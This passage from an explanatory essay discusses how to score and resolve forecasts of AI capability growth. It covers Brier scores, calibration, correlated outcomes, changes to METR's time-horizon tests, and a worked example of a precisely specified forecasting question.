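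There is better evidence that the ability itself improved sharply. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The forecast almost certainly predicted slower progress than occurred, but nobody can say how many minutes it was off by.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% isn't wrong just because the event fails to happen. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score:

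score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

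In an informal poll, METR's staff gave an average chance of 68% that the longest reported time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week counts, both happened. The forecasts then get Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.50, where lower is better. The average score is 0.30, so the people who run the test did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to both questions (0.25).

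It would be unfair to conclude much from this. Only 10 or 12 people answered each question, and one measurement settled both.

### Why the record is so thin

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose another forecaster's "80%" events happen only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of telling the two forecasters apart requires about 30 independent questions.

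AI forecasting has nothing like 30 independent questions. The measurement of GPT-6 Astra bears on Cotra's forecasts, Greenblatt's trend and both questions in the METR poll, so an error in that measurement would affect them all. Before that, the arrival of reasoning models raised scores on many benchmarks at once. If every pair of n outcomes has the same correlation ρ, a standard approximation for the number of independent outcomes they are worth is

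effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.9. Thirty questions would say little more about a forecaster's skill than two.

Longer forecasts take years to resolve. Greenblatt gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would have required the length of tasks AI could complete to double every 96 days on average. That forecast is still open, as is the final result of Ho and colleagues' projection, which runs to October 2028.

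### When the answer depends on the test

Suppose someone had asked in autumn 2025 whether any model released that year would have a horizon of more than five hours. On December 31 the answer was no, because the longest horizon METR had published was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. In January METR changed its tasks, which raised its estimate for the same model by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes, and the answer became yes. METR (2026) attributes changes like this mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

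The timing of publication could also change the answer. GPT-5.2 came out in December with a horizon of about six hours, but METR's page did not list it until February 4. It would count for a question about models *released* by the end of the year, but not for one about horizons *reported* by then.

A new version of a test can change forecasts even of events the test doesn't measure. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new models and partly because the group switched to METR's new test suite. A reader who sees only the two dates can't tell how much of the change came from progress in AI.

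Unclear units can also make a forecast hard to score. Ho and colleagues projected a capability of about 4.4 units by October 2028 and translated it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks. These differ by a factor of about four, or two doublings, so a scorer would have to settle which kind of week they meant.

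Vague milestones are harder still to resolve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's official prediction that "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By that date people will be able to argue either that the prediction came true or that it failed, since one system can solve a longstanding mathematical conjecture and still struggle to judge which of two research proposals is better.

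### A question that can be settled

A good question settles as many of these arguments as possible before anyone knows the answer. Here is an example based on TH2, the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026.

**Will any publicly available AI model released by June 30, 2027 have a 50% time horizon at least five times as long as GPT-6 Astra's?**

- **Test version:** the TH2 tasks as METR published them on November 20, 2026. Results from later suites don't count. If METR corrects an error in scoring or fitting, the correction applies to both models.
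- **Setup:** METR's own evaluation, with no human help during the task and the same token limit for both models. METR chooses the scaffold for each model. Runs with cheating count as failures.
- **Threshold:** a ratio of 5.0 between METR's central estimates. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, this means 200 hours of human working time.
- **Dates:** the model must be out by June 30, 2027, and METR must publish the result by September 30, 2027.
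- **Resolution source:** METR's public time-horizon page, as saved on September 30, 2027. Later changes don't reopen the question.
- **Saturation:** if METR says that TH2 can no longer measure the leading model reliably, and its 95% interval includes the threshold or METR gives no interval, the answer is "too long to measure".
- **No result:** if METR publishes no TH2 estimate for any model released in 2027, for reasons other than saturation, the question is void.

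The threshold is a ratio of the two models' horizons rather than a number of hours because a systematic error in METR's human times, like the one ErnestScribbler modelled, cancels out if it affects both models equally. The choice of success curve could still decide a close case, because the alternatives METR tried might not shorten both horizons by the same amount.

Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the leading model would reach about 250 hours by the end of June 2027 if the recent doubling time of 3.6 months holds, and about 100 hours if the older one of seven months does. A fivefold rise, to 200 hours, requires a doubling roughly every 4.1 months. Whether it happens therefore depends on which trend continues, so a forecaster can't safely give it a probability of 1% or 99%.

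"Too long to measure" has to be a separate answer because saturation is most likely when progress is fast. Voiding the question in that case would remove from the record some of the outcomes that count against forecasts of slow progress. Cotra allowed for this in her January forecast, whose 80th percentile was a value that METR might be unable to measure in practice.

When a question has three possible answers, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all three. A forecaster might give 45% to yes, 35% to no and 20% to "too long to measure". If the answer is yes, the score is 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.20², or about 0.47. If the answer is "too long to measure", the score is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.80², or about 0.97. A forecaster who expects METR to run out of long tasks again should put more than 20% on "too long to measure".
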